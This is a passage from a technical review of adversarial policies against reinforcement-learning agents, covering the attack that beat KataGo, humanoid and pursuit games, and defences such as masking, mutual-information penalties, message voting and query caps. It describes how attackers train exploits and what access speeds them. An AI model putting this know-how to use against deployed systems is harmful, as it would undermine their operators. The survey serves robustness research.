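| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 per cent. The adversary still probably wins more than half its games against an opponent using ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

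Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game. It chose a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The games were against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits.

The finished adversary had trained against much deeper search, and it set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, up from 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games the adversary had won against a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

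An older version of the adversary lost some games against KataGo with search because it modelled its victim without search, which takes less compute. When it simulated the victim's search in full, it won every game. Testing only against the weaker attack can therefore make a victim look safer than it is. With unlimited search, KataGo would find the right move every time, but current hardware falls far short of the search required. KataGo's developers have since trained it on cyclic positions, which stopped this adversary but not later ones.

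### Other programs and another kind of network

At least two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary was still planning for KataGo's replies.

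Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better after studying the adversary's games and learning to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same online server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one network's weights.

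The programs probably all used convolutional neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information with every other part within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play, so it did not learn from games by convolutional programs. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

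The new program, a transformer, had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. That training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11 points, where information has less distance to travel.

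The test shows that the weakness does not require convolution. It does not show whether the cause is self-play or something more general about deep learning, because the transformer was a deep network trained by self-play. It also does not show that every transformer would fail. This one had about 3 per cent as much training as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better. In *ResTNet* (2024), Wu and colleagues found that a hybrid of convolutional and transformer designs was stronger than a similar convolutional network and more robust on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

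### Partners who mean no harm

In a purely competitive game, self-play at least rewards agents for finding weaknesses, since each copy gains by beating the other. In a cooperative game the copies share a reward, so each learns to work around the other's weaknesses. The resulting agent can do very well with its own copy and badly with partners that play differently.

It is harder to demonstrate this with an adversarial policy, because a partner trained to lower the shared score can simply refuse to cooperate. No agent could do well with such a partner, so its success proves nothing about the victim. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, avoid this by allowing only partners that would be the best possible teammate for somebody. With $U$ for the shared reward, the attacker solves

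$$\min_{\alpha} \; U(\alpha,\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\nu') \text{ for some policy } \nu'.$$

The paper illustrates the constraint with a small game in which the victim chooses between A and B. One of its partner's options, E, scores −1 whatever the victim does. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, and the victim can learn nothing from this. The constraint excludes E because E is never a best response. If the victim always plays A, the constrained adversary picks D, which is the best response to a victim that plays B. The victim can improve against this partner by sometimes playing B. Choosing A and B equally often guarantees it an expected score of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

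The constraint would be hard to check directly in a larger game, so Lauffer and colleagues build it into the training. The adversarial partner trains only to score well with a third agent, the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game, and never trains to hurt the victim. The manipulator adjusts its play so that its partner learns habits that will fail with the victim. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, since the ordinary adversary is already a best response to the victim.

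A fixed policy that scored 240 with its own copy reportedly scored only 4.6 with a partner found in this way. A drop that large would mean that a high self-play score poorly predicts how an agent will do with a sensible stranger. It would not show that most strangers cause such a collapse, because the method searches for the worst of them. But the partner is not trying to cause harm during play, so a deployed agent might meet one like it even if nobody planned an attack.

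### What strong play is still worth

An exploitable agent can still be the better choice if the alternative plays badly even when nobody attacks it. In team pursuit, Ma and colleagues' MADDPG-trained predators reportedly still caught the prey in about 58 per cent of episodes while under attack. Hand-written predators caught rule-following prey in only 26 per cent of episodes without any attack. On these figures, a user who feared attacks would do better with the learned team.

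The hand-written predators' performance held steady against the adversarial prey, but nobody had trained an attack against them, so this is weak evidence of how they would do in the worst case. Training one could only widen the learned team's lead, because the best response to the hand-written predators would hold them to 26 per cent or less.

In Go, by contrast, a human novice comfortably beats the cyclic adversary, while KataGo with 4,096 visits wins fewer than 3 games in 100 against it. Ordinary skill still helped the learned predators under attack, but it gave KataGo almost no help once the adversary had trapped it.

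### Does robustness cost ordinary strength?

In many tasks outside games, such as image classification, making a system more robust can lower its accuracy on normal inputs. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no such fundamental trade-off because it is zero-sum and inherently adversarial. An equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so the same policy works against both ordinary and adversarial opponents.

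This guarantee is a minimum, and a less cautious policy can sometimes score higher. In rock-paper-scissors, uniformly random play gains nothing from an opponent who favours rock, while always playing paper would beat that opponent more often but be fully predictable. The trade-off between safety and exploiting weak opponents is milder in Go, where a win by half a point counts as much as a win by a hundred. A perfect player would win every game from the favoured side against any opponent.

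So far, training for robustness has not made a Go program robust while preserving its strength. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against new adversaries, and the resulting network lost 66 per cent of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. They had chosen to accept some loss of strength, with 18 per cent of the training games played against an adversary that is bad at Go. Because this result comes from one procedure, and the retrained network was still exploitable, it does not establish that a robust Go program must be weaker.

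Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation for this gap between theory and practice. They study single agents whose observations an attacker can alter slightly, so their results apply to adversarial opponents only by analogy. If the permitted changes never alter which action is best, there is a policy that is best in every state under attack and also optimal when nobody attacks. Earlier theory had suggested that optimality and robustness might conflict outright, because a policy that is best in every state under attack may not exist in general.

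Training did not expose the weakness. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker in four simulated movement tasks. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
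| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training prevented the collapse under attack, but it cut the return without an attack by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the way the algorithms learn. Robust training, like standard training, improves the policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps, which can happen far from the best policy. A full-strength attacker creates many more of these stopping points, and the policies found there tend to resist attack but earn low returns. Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training. Its agents consistently did better than those trained with the plain robust method, both with and without an attack, so at least part of the drop came from the training method rather than the task.

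## What the victim observes

A fixed policy turns observations into actions, and in a shared environment the opponent produces some of those observations. An attacker can therefore affect the victim without touching it. Hiding the opponent from the victim prevents this, but it also removes information that the victim needs against ordinary players.

### How an opponent becomes an input

In the humanoid games, the victim's observation is $o = (x, p)$, where $x$ describes its own body and $p$ holds 24 numbers for the positions of its opponent's joints. The victim's policy is $\nu(b \mid x, p)$. When the adversary bends a knee, some of the numbers in $p$ change at the next step. The same network processes $x$ and $p$ and outputs commands to the victim's joints, so the angle of a blocker's knee can change how a runner several metres away swings its hip.

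The adversary can also change $x$ by pushing or tripping the victim. In Go, the victim observes only the board. About half the stones are the opponent's, and no program could play sensibly without observing them.

An opponent has to obey the laws of motion, so every value of $p$ that reaches the victim is true. A defence that looks for faulty sensors or forged data would find nothing wrong.

### Hiding the blocker from the runner

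Gleave and colleagues used masking to find out which route their adversary relied on in *You Shall Not Pass*. They replaced $p$ with a constant $c$, a typical starting position for the opponent, so that the runner's policy became

$$\nu_{\text{mask}}(b \mid x, p) = \nu(b \mid x, c).$$

The runner kept the same weights, and the same adversarial blocker played against both versions. If the blocker had been winning by getting in the way, the runner should have done worse with the mask. The table gives the share of games that each blocker won.

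| Blocker | Against the runner that sees it | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. The other humanoid games showed a similar but less clear pattern. Against a normal blocker, however, the masked runner did much worse than it had without the mask.

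The experiment identifies the cause of the failure, but it does not test masking as a defence, because the adversary was trained against the runner that could see and no attacker was trained against the masked one. The normal blocker wins 78 per cent of games against the masked runner, so the masked runner's worst opponent must win at least that often. The corresponding figure for the original runner is 86 per cent, which is also a lower bound, so these results do not show which runner is more exploitable.

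The masked runner's drop against normal blockers probably overstates how much seeing the opponent helps. The runner had learned to run with a view of its opponent, and then had to act as if the blocker never left its starting position. A runner trained without that view might learn to swerve or to react to contact.

### Does a larger input make the victim easier to attack?

Several studies of image classifiers have concluded that inputs with more dimensions make them easier to fool. Gleave and colleagues proposed that the same holds for the part of an agent's observation that its opponent controls. A simplified calculation shows why it might. Suppose the victim's preference for one action over another were a weighted sum of the opponent's coordinates, $z = \sum_i w_i p_i$. An opponent that can shift each of $d$ coordinates by up to $\Delta$ can then shift the preference by up to

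$$\Delta \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|,$$

which grows in proportion to $d$ if the weights are of similar size. Real networks are not linear and real joints do not move independently, so this is only a rough guide.

Gleave and colleagues compared the two versions of *Sumo*. The opponent controls 15 of the victim's inputs when both players have four-legged ant bodies, and 24 when both are humanoids. The adversaries won much less often against the ants, as the hypothesis predicts.

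But the bodies differ in more than the number of inputs. A player loses at *Sumo* by falling, and a four-legged body is harder to topple than a two-legged one, so the humanoid victims may have lost more often because they balance less well. The ant adversary also has fewer joints to attack with. And the three humanoid victims all had 24 such inputs, yet their adversaries' win rates ranged from 45 to 88 per cent, so the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would keep the humanoid body, vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim sees, and train new victims and adversaries for each number.

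### Why information can hurt a learned agent

An ideal decision-maker never loses, on average, by looking at free information before it acts. Gleave and colleagues cite I. J. Good's 1967 work for this result. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent does not know and $u(b,\theta)$ for its payoff from action $b$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,\theta) \mid p]\right] \ge \max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,\theta)].$$

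On the left, the agent picks the best action after seeing $p$, while on the right it picks one without seeing $p$. An agent that sees $p$ can still choose the action it would have chosen otherwise, so seeing $p$ cannot lower its expected payoff.

The result assumes that the agent has correct probabilities and acts on them perfectly. Suppose a runner must pass a blocker on the left or the right, and in 90 per cent of games normal blockers lean towards the side they are about to guard. A runner that always goes the opposite way to the lean wins 90 per cent of its games, while one that ignores the lean and guesses wins 50 per cent. If an adversary learns to lean one way and guard the other, the runner that watches the lean loses every game, while the one that guesses still wins half.

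An ideal agent that correctly believed a fraction $q$ of blockers are adversaries of this kind would expect the lean to be accurate with probability $0.9(1-q)$. It would trust the lean when $q$ is below 4/9 and do the opposite when $q$ is higher, so it would win at least half its games. A frozen policy cannot revise its estimate of $q$ unless it has learned to do so using memory. If such tricks were rare in self-play, the policy will act as though $q$ were close to zero.

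A similar inequality holds for the worst case. In a zero-sum game, a victim that sees $p$ can still use any policy that ignores it, so the most robust policy with $p$ is at least as robust as the most robust policy without it. Masking $p$ can help only because training with $p$ fails to find the most robust policy.

A blocker lying on the floor gives no false hint about where it will go, and the runner should simply run past. Instead, the runner's own movements go wrong, and its network's activations look unusual. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the policy may rely on features that help against normal opponents but that an adversary can easily manipulate.

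### Penalising dependence on what the agent has seen

A developer can penalize an agent for reacting to its inputs instead of hiding them. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) does this with a method called MIR3, for cooperative teams in which an attacker takes over one or more members. The remaining teammates are the victims, and the attacker harms them only by acting in the shared environment.

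Let $h_t$ be the history of what the agents have observed and done up to step $t$. The mutual information between history and action,

$$I(h_t; b_t) = H(b_t) - H(b_t \mid h_t),$$

measures how much better one can predict the victims' actions by knowing their history. Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information is zero if the agents choose actions with the same probabilities whatever they have seen. MIR3 trains the team to solve

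$$\max_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; b_t)\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. During training, an extra network estimates an upper bound on the mutual information for each agent. The algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the total from the reward and then updates the policies in the usual way. No adversary takes part.

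A hijacked teammate's odd behaviour changes the state of the game, which affects the other agents' histories. Agents that depend less on the details of their histories should be harder to mislead. The paper gives a proof that the penalised reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with performance under attack. The proof assumes that histories are uniformly distributed when averaged over all possible attacks, which the paper acknowledges may not hold. The derivation also drops the reward earned under attack, so it doesn't guarantee how many games a defended team would win.

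The experiments are more persuasive, because the researchers ran an adaptive attack against each finished team. They tested the teams in six battles from the video game StarCraft II and in a task where ten robots must gather in one place. When one member was hijacked, MIR3 teams did better than teams trained with up to four earlier defences, all of which explicitly prepare for attackers. Training with MIR3 took between 3 and 17 per cent longer than training an undefended team. In a test with ten small physical robots, MIR3 earned about 14 per cent more reward than the best alternative, although the adversary had trained only in simulation. Performance was worse in the largest battle, where even MIR3 teams sometimes failed to attack the same enemy together.

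In one StarCraft battle, a penalty $\lambda$ of up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its normal play. With larger penalties, the agents could no longer use their history, and performance collapsed with and without an attack.

These results may not carry over to a hostile opponent in a two-player game, because MIR3 is meant for situations where any of several teammates might turn hostile. According to the paper, training directly against worst-case adversaries may work better when there are only one or a few threats, and a two-player game has only one. The penalty also applies equally to a humanoid's reactions to its own loss of balance and to the blocker's posture.

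### Finding the inputs that others control

A more selective defence would first work out which inputs other agents can influence. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this for cooperative teams. For each number $d$ in agent $i$'s observation, they calculate

$$I\big(o^i_{d,t+1};\, b^j_t \mid b^i_t, h_t\big),$$

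which measures how much agent $j$'s action reveals about that number one step later, given agent $i$'s own action and the history. In a StarCraft battle with eight units on the team, the highest scores went to the numbers that describe the other units, as one would hope.

The training method uses these scores to disrupt cooperation. Before each game, it splits the team at random into two groups and zeroes the inputs through which each group sees the other. It also sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have little connection to what the other group is doing. Lee and colleagues compared zeroing the chosen inputs with adding random noise and with adding noise calculated from the network's gradients to do the most damage. They then removed one teammate at random and measured how often the rest of the team won.

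| Change to the chosen inputs during training | Win rate, eight marines | Win rate, mixed squad with a medic |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 7.2 |
| Random noise | 78.1% ± 13.3 | 71.9% ± 22.1 |
| Gradient-based noise | 38.5% ± 7.4 | 77.6% ± 3.6 |

Zeroing gave the highest average in both battles, though the results with random noise varied so much that it is unclear whether noise is worse. These battles tested the loss of a teammate rather than an attack. The paper's other tests do include attackers, but those attackers edit the team's observations and actions directly, so the tests don't show how such a team would fare against a newly trained opponent.

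A developer could use the same score to find which of a victim's inputs its opponent changes. The score depends on how the other agents behaved in the games used to calculate it, so an input that normal opponents never change would score zero even if an adversary could change it at will.

### Voting over teammates' messages

When several sources report on the same thing, a victim can compare them and need not trust any one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, apply this idea to teams whose members send one another messages. With $N$ agents, each receives $N-1$ messages at every step. The attacker may change up to $C$ of them in any way it likes, and the victim does not know which. The defence requires the attacker to control fewer than half the messages:

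$$C < \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

During training, the agent learns to act on only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. After deployment, it runs the trained policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the action chosen most often. If actions are continuous, such as accelerations, it takes the median of each component.

Suppose there are ten agents and the attacker controls two of the nine messages that one of them receives. With $k = 2$ there are 36 subsets. Of these, 21 contain only honest messages and 15 contain at least one corrupted message. An action with at least 16 votes must therefore have support from at least one honest subset. In general, the guarantee for discrete actions requires the winning number of votes to exceed

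$$\binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

If the vote passes this threshold, the victim takes an action it might also have taken without an attack. A second condition is that honest subsets outnumber the rest, as 21 outnumbers 15 here. If both conditions hold at every step, the victim's total reward cannot fall below the lowest reward the trained policy could earn with honest messages under any choice of subsets. This guarantee holds for any method of attack, including one trained against the defended victim, but the minimum may be low if some subsets lead to poor decisions.

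For continuous actions, the second condition alone ensures that each component of the chosen action lies within the range suggested by honest subsets. If those subsets recommend driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, the car will drive at a speed between the two. This is usually safe, but an action in the middle of the range can be worse than either extreme, as when one subset recommends passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right. The reward guarantee for continuous actions therefore depends on how much the outcome varies within the range.

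Sun and colleagues tested the defence on a food-gathering game with nine agents and an inventory task with ten, using attackers trained by reinforcement learning to send the most harmful messages. With one or two corrupted messages, the voting agents earned about as much as without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but they still did better than the alternatives. Undefended agents, and agents trained against learned attackers, sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages at all. Larger subsets improve normal play because the agent gets more information from its teammates, but they are also more likely to contain a corrupted message. In the ten-agent example, raising $k$ to 3 would leave only 35 of 84 subsets free of corrupted messages.

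Voting would not help the runner against the adversarial blocker. All 24 numbers that describe the blocker's body depend on what the blocker does, so a majority vote among them would not remove its influence. Adding teammates who report what they see would not help either, since they would all truthfully report a blocker lying on the floor. Voting protects a team against false reports from a minority of its members, but not against an opponent that really does adopt a harmful posture.

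### Why smoothing out small errors is not enough

Many defences train an agent to choose the same action when its input changes slightly, and they can work very well against the attack they are designed for. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studied four robots navigating an 8-by-8 grid, each seeing only the cells around it. Each input is 0 or 1, showing for instance whether another robot occupies a cell, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.2. An undefended team succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time without an attack and 2.5 per cent under the worst attack. Training on altered inputs, with a penalty for reacting to small changes, raised success under the worst attack to 59.2 per cent. Adding a term based on randomised smoothing raised it to 77.5 per cent, with almost no loss of normal performance.

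Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an observation many times and picks the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top action comes up with probability $p_A$, no change to the observation smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed policy's choice. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length. The smoothing term in Ahmed's training pushes this radius above a target value. The guarantee itself applies only to the smoothed policy, though, and the robots run the original policy without the added noise.

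An opponent's ordinary moves are much larger than the changes these methods allow for. If another robot moves to the next cell, one input falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Each changes by five times the attacker's limit in Ahmed's tests, and the total change has length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Even if the top action came up 99 per cent of the time, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.61 to cover a single step by one robot. That much noise would make occupied and empty cells almost indistinguishable to the policy. Sun and colleagues similarly note that replacing one word in a message can produce a large numerical change that is still hard to notice.

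More noise would not solve the problem, because the victim often ought to respond to the changes an opponent causes in its observations. A robot that acts the same way whether its neighbour is beside it or directly in front will cause collisions. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. The victim should ignore small sensor errors because they leave the real situation unchanged, but an opponent's move changes the game itself and affects later steps. Ahmed therefore treats adversarial policies as a different threat.

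### Choosing what to let the victim see

A designer should measure how much each input contributes in normal play. The fairest comparison is between two victims trained from the start against the same ordinary opponents, one with the input and one without it. A coarser version of the input may sometimes be enough. For example, a runner needs the blocker's rough position but may not need the angle of every joint, and the position of the blocker's torso would take only three numbers. The blocker would still control those numbers, so the smaller input would need testing like any other.

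The designer also needs to know who can change the input, and by how much. The runner's opponent alone sets its own joint positions, while both players affect the runner's contact forces. The designer should set the limit by what the rules allow an opponent to do, which may go well beyond what normal opponents have done so far. If several independent parties supply the same information, the designer can use voting, but two sensors pointed at the same opponent are not independent for this purpose.

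The victim still has to face an adaptive attack, whatever the designer removes from its observations or keeps. An adversary could no longer use its posture to confuse a masked runner, but it could still block or trip the runner. In some games, there is little to remove. A Go program has to see every stone, so any protection must come from how it responds to them.

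## What the attacker can see and how often it can play

A deployer can also try to restrict the attacker by limiting its view of the game, the number of games it plays or its access to the victim's network. Only limiting the view has been tested directly, in the pursuit games, and it gave the victims very little protection.

### Three restrictions on the attacker's view

In Ma and colleagues' pursuit games, the predators see the whole state, and only the attacker's prey have a restricted view. Each restriction models a limit that real robots and drones face.

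- **Random loss.** At each step, the prey fail to see each predator with a fixed probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, as if an obstacle were in the way or a sensor had failed.
- **Limited range.** The prey see only predators within a set distance, between 0.5 and 2 units. For comparison, the laser scanner on one commercial robot dog has a range of 30 metres.
- **Hidden region.** In *World Communication*, the prey cannot see predators inside the forest, which moves to a random place at the start of each episode.

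A prey animal that sees three predators faces a different problem from one that sees none. Ma and colleagues' method, SUB-PLAY, therefore trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators, and the prey switch between these policies during play. With $N$ predators, each visible with probability $\mu$, the prey see exactly $k$ of them in a fraction

$$\binom{N}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{N-k}$$

of steps. If there are three predators and the prey miss each one a quarter of the time, they see all three in 42 per cent of steps but none in only 1.6 per cent. The policy for seeing none would get almost no practice, so the policies share experience. A policy receives more from the others when it has little of its own, and most of it comes from situations with a similar number of visible predators.

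Sharing made a large difference in one test with a 25 per cent chance of missing each predator. Plain victim-play held the predators to a catch rate of 78 per cent, and separate policies without sharing did worse, at 83 per cent. Sharing brought the rate down to 62 per cent, and keeping only the best-tested version of each policy brought it to 58 per cent.

### How little a restricted view protects the victim

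Ma and colleagues score the victims by the harmonic mean of their catch rate and collision frequency. The catch rate is usually the smaller of the two, so the score depends mainly on it. SUB-PLAY cut the score to an average of 51.98 per cent of its baseline under random loss, 55.71 per cent under limited range and 59.07 per cent with a hidden region.

These figures show that the attack works, but their baseline is play against scripted prey, so they don't show whether the restrictions weakened it. A better comparison is with an attacker that sees everything. The table averages the predators' catch rates under random loss over five combinations of team sizes and two training algorithms. A lower rate means a stronger attack.

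| Chance of missing each predator | Plain victim-play | Victim-play starting with earlier versions of the victim | SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| 25% | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| 50% | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| 75% | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| 100% | 59% | 59% | 50% |

Going from a full view to no view of the predators raised the catch rate by only about two percentage points, both for plain victim-play and for SUB-PLAY. Range made no more difference, and SUB-PLAY's average stayed between 50 and 52 per cent at every distance. The exception is the attack in the middle column, which worked in order through six saved versions of the victim from its training. This helped a lot when the prey could see the predators and not at all when they couldn't.

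SUB-PLAY did best when the prey missed a quarter of what they could have seen. Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding a little information simplifies the attacker's input, and that an attacker might do so deliberately early in training. But part of the gain may come from SUB-PLAY itself, because an attacker with a full view always sees every predator and so uses only one of its separate policies. Under plain victim-play, hiding a quarter of the sightings strengthened the attack in only four of the ten set-ups, compared with seven for SUB-PLAY.

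### Learning from the score alone

It may seem strange that prey can learn to beat predators they never see. But an attacker does not need to observe its victim to learn from the results of its own actions. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the adversary's policy. In the formula for $V(\alpha,\nu)$ in a team game, everything that depends on the victim is inside the factor $C_\nu(\tau)$, which does not change with $\theta$. Differentiating gives

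$$\nabla_\theta V(\alpha_\theta,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[G(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \alpha_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right].$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the attacker plays some games and records its own observations and actions and its total reward $G(\tau)$. It then makes the actions from high-scoring games more likely. The algorithms in the pursuit experiments estimate the gradient differently, but they also learn from the attacker's own records. A blindfolded rock-paper-scissors player who hears only the score could still discover that paper does best against an opponent who favours rock.

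The score also gives the attacker information about the victim that none of the three restrictions hides. A collision lowers the prey's reward, so even prey that cannot see a predator can tell that they have run into one.

The prey's tactics suggest that this result depends on the game. They fled to the edges of the map at top speed in different directions and mostly stayed there, and in *World Communication* they ignored the food and the forest. Fleeing this way takes little knowledge of where the predators are, and it works because prey are faster. In Go, an adversary could not set up the cyclic trap without seeing the stones. Restricting the attacker's view should protect the victim better when the attacker has to react closely to the victim's actions, but the pursuit games are a poor test of this.

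### Training under one view and attacking under another

An attacker's view may differ between training and attack, for example because of fog. Ma and colleagues tested adversaries under visibility settings they had not trained on. Adversaries trained with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of missing each predator still worked at the other two rates, and those trained with one viewing range also worked with the others. Transfer was weaker to and from the extremes, where the adversary, playing the prey, saw either all the predators or none. Training at an extreme trains only one of the adversary's separate policies, so it has no trained policy for when it sees only some of the predators.

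A deployer therefore can't count on fog or a shorter sensor range to defeat an adversary trained in somewhat different conditions. However, the evidence comes from two small, flat simulations. Ma and colleagues attribute this limitation to a shortage of suitable team games with restricted views. The attacker also knew the number of predators, and the predators always had a full view, so the results don't show what happens when both sides have restricted views.

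### From watching games to holding the weights

An attacker's access to the victim itself can range from watching its games to holding a copy of its network.

An attacker that can only watch could record situations and the victim's responses, train a network to imitate the victim, and then attack the imitation. But ordinary games rarely reach the positions where an attack succeeds, so the imitation would probably be least reliable in those positions. Ma and colleagues leave learning only from recorded games to future work. Records of a successful attack are much more useful. Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic trap from them and used it to beat a KataGo bot without access to that bot's weights or network outputs.

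Playing against the victim lets the attacker choose which situations to explore and see how they turn out. The humanoid and pursuit attackers needed no other access. More recently, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described an attack that uses a large language model and a method for identifying critical states, also without access to the victim's policy model.

An attacker can get more out of each game by building its own model of the victim. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, an imitator plays against the adversary while another network, $D$, judges whether the imitator's actions look like the victim's. For action $b$ in state $s$, the imitator receives

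$$\log D(s,b) - r_\alpha(s),$$

where $r_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward. The imitator therefore learns to behave like the victim while also making the adversary's task harder. In four simulated contests, three between humanoids and one between four-legged ants, the resulting adversaries won or tied more often than those from earlier methods. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of imitation took tens of millions of timesteps, and they expect that Go would need more.

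An attacker that can query the victim's network can predict what the victim would do in positions that have not arisen. The Go adversaries use these predictions to plan ahead, as does Timbers and colleagues' method for estimating exploitability. More accurate predictions can help a great deal. Wang and colleagues' early adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing, won 15 per cent of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it predicted moves from the raw network, and 88 per cent when it also simulated KataGo's search. In a later attack by Tseng and colleagues on a retrained KataGo, the adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 13 per cent without any search of its own. That drop overstates what the queries contribute, because removing the search also removes the adversary's own planning. The adversary had also trained with queries in both cases.

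An attacker with the victim's weights can run the victim privately as often as it likes and examine its internal workings. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, measured the benefit of this access in simulated football, where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims, then four types of adversary against them, each for 50 million timesteps. One type observed only the game. Another also observed the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing. The other two observed the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, with or without those outputs.

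All three types of attacker with extra information beat the one that saw only the game. The two that saw the victim's activations did best, and after 5 million timesteps they matched what the game-only attacker achieved after 50 million. These attackers received the information before the victim's action took effect. To do the same in a real match, an attacker would have to run a copy of the victim on the same observations. This is easy when both sides see the same pitch, but harder if the victim has private sensors.

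The Go adversaries needed only the outputs of KataGo's network, not its weights. Locking the weights inside a product therefore prevents attacks like the one in the football experiment, but if the product still exposes the network's outputs, it doesn't prevent the kind of attack that beat KataGo.

### Limiting the number of games

If an attacker can play the victim only through an online service, the deployer can cap the number of games per account. The number of games that past attacks used is a rough guide to how much a cap would help. The pursuit figure assumes 25 steps per episode, as in the victims' training. The last column shows how long each attack would take from one account limited to 50 games a day.

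| Attack | Games used in training | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, SUB-PLAY | about 800 | 16 days |
| Go, early passing | 91,800 | 5 years |
| Go, cyclic trap | 1,010,000 | 55 years |

None of these studies tested a cap, so its value as a defence is inferred from how much training the attacks needed. An attacker with 100 accounts could play enough games to train the cyclic attack in about seven months. That delay might still deter a casual attacker, especially if the deployer checks identities or charges for games. In the pursuit games, a cap loose enough for ordinary users would barely slow the attack.

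Casper and colleagues point out that limited interaction is normal for systems that developers control through an online interface. Their results also suggest that capping interaction and keeping the network secret reinforce each other. In football, an attacker with access to the network's activations needed only a tenth of the training to reach a given level, so a leak of the network could make a cap much less effective.

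A cap on network queries might restrict a Go attacker more than a cap on games. The adversary uses 600 visits for each move it makes, and many of these visits query KataGo's network, which could add up to tens of thousands of queries a game. A cap would not protect the victim if the attacker can buy a copy of it or already has an attack. Pelrine's 15 games would fit within almost any daily limit.

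### Keeping outputs and weights private

Experiments only partly support withholding the network's outputs as a defence. It is not enough on its own, since the humanoid and pursuit attacks worked without those outputs. In football, access to the outputs helped the attacker, so hiding them should make an attack somewhat weaker or slower. Hiding them would probably make more difference in Go, where the attacker uses the outputs to plan, but Wang and colleagues did not train a Go adversary from scratch without them. It would also hurt the many users who analyse positions with KataGo.

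The case for keeping weights private is an inference too. The football results show how much an attacker gains from seeing inside the network, and a public copy also removes any limit on practice games. But secrecy protects a deployed model much less if a closely related model is already public. The bot that Pelrine beat was a custom version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues attacked the retrained KataGo without access to its eight intermediate versions. They started with an early adversary trained against public KataGo networks, then trained it further with queries to the final version. This took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the victim.

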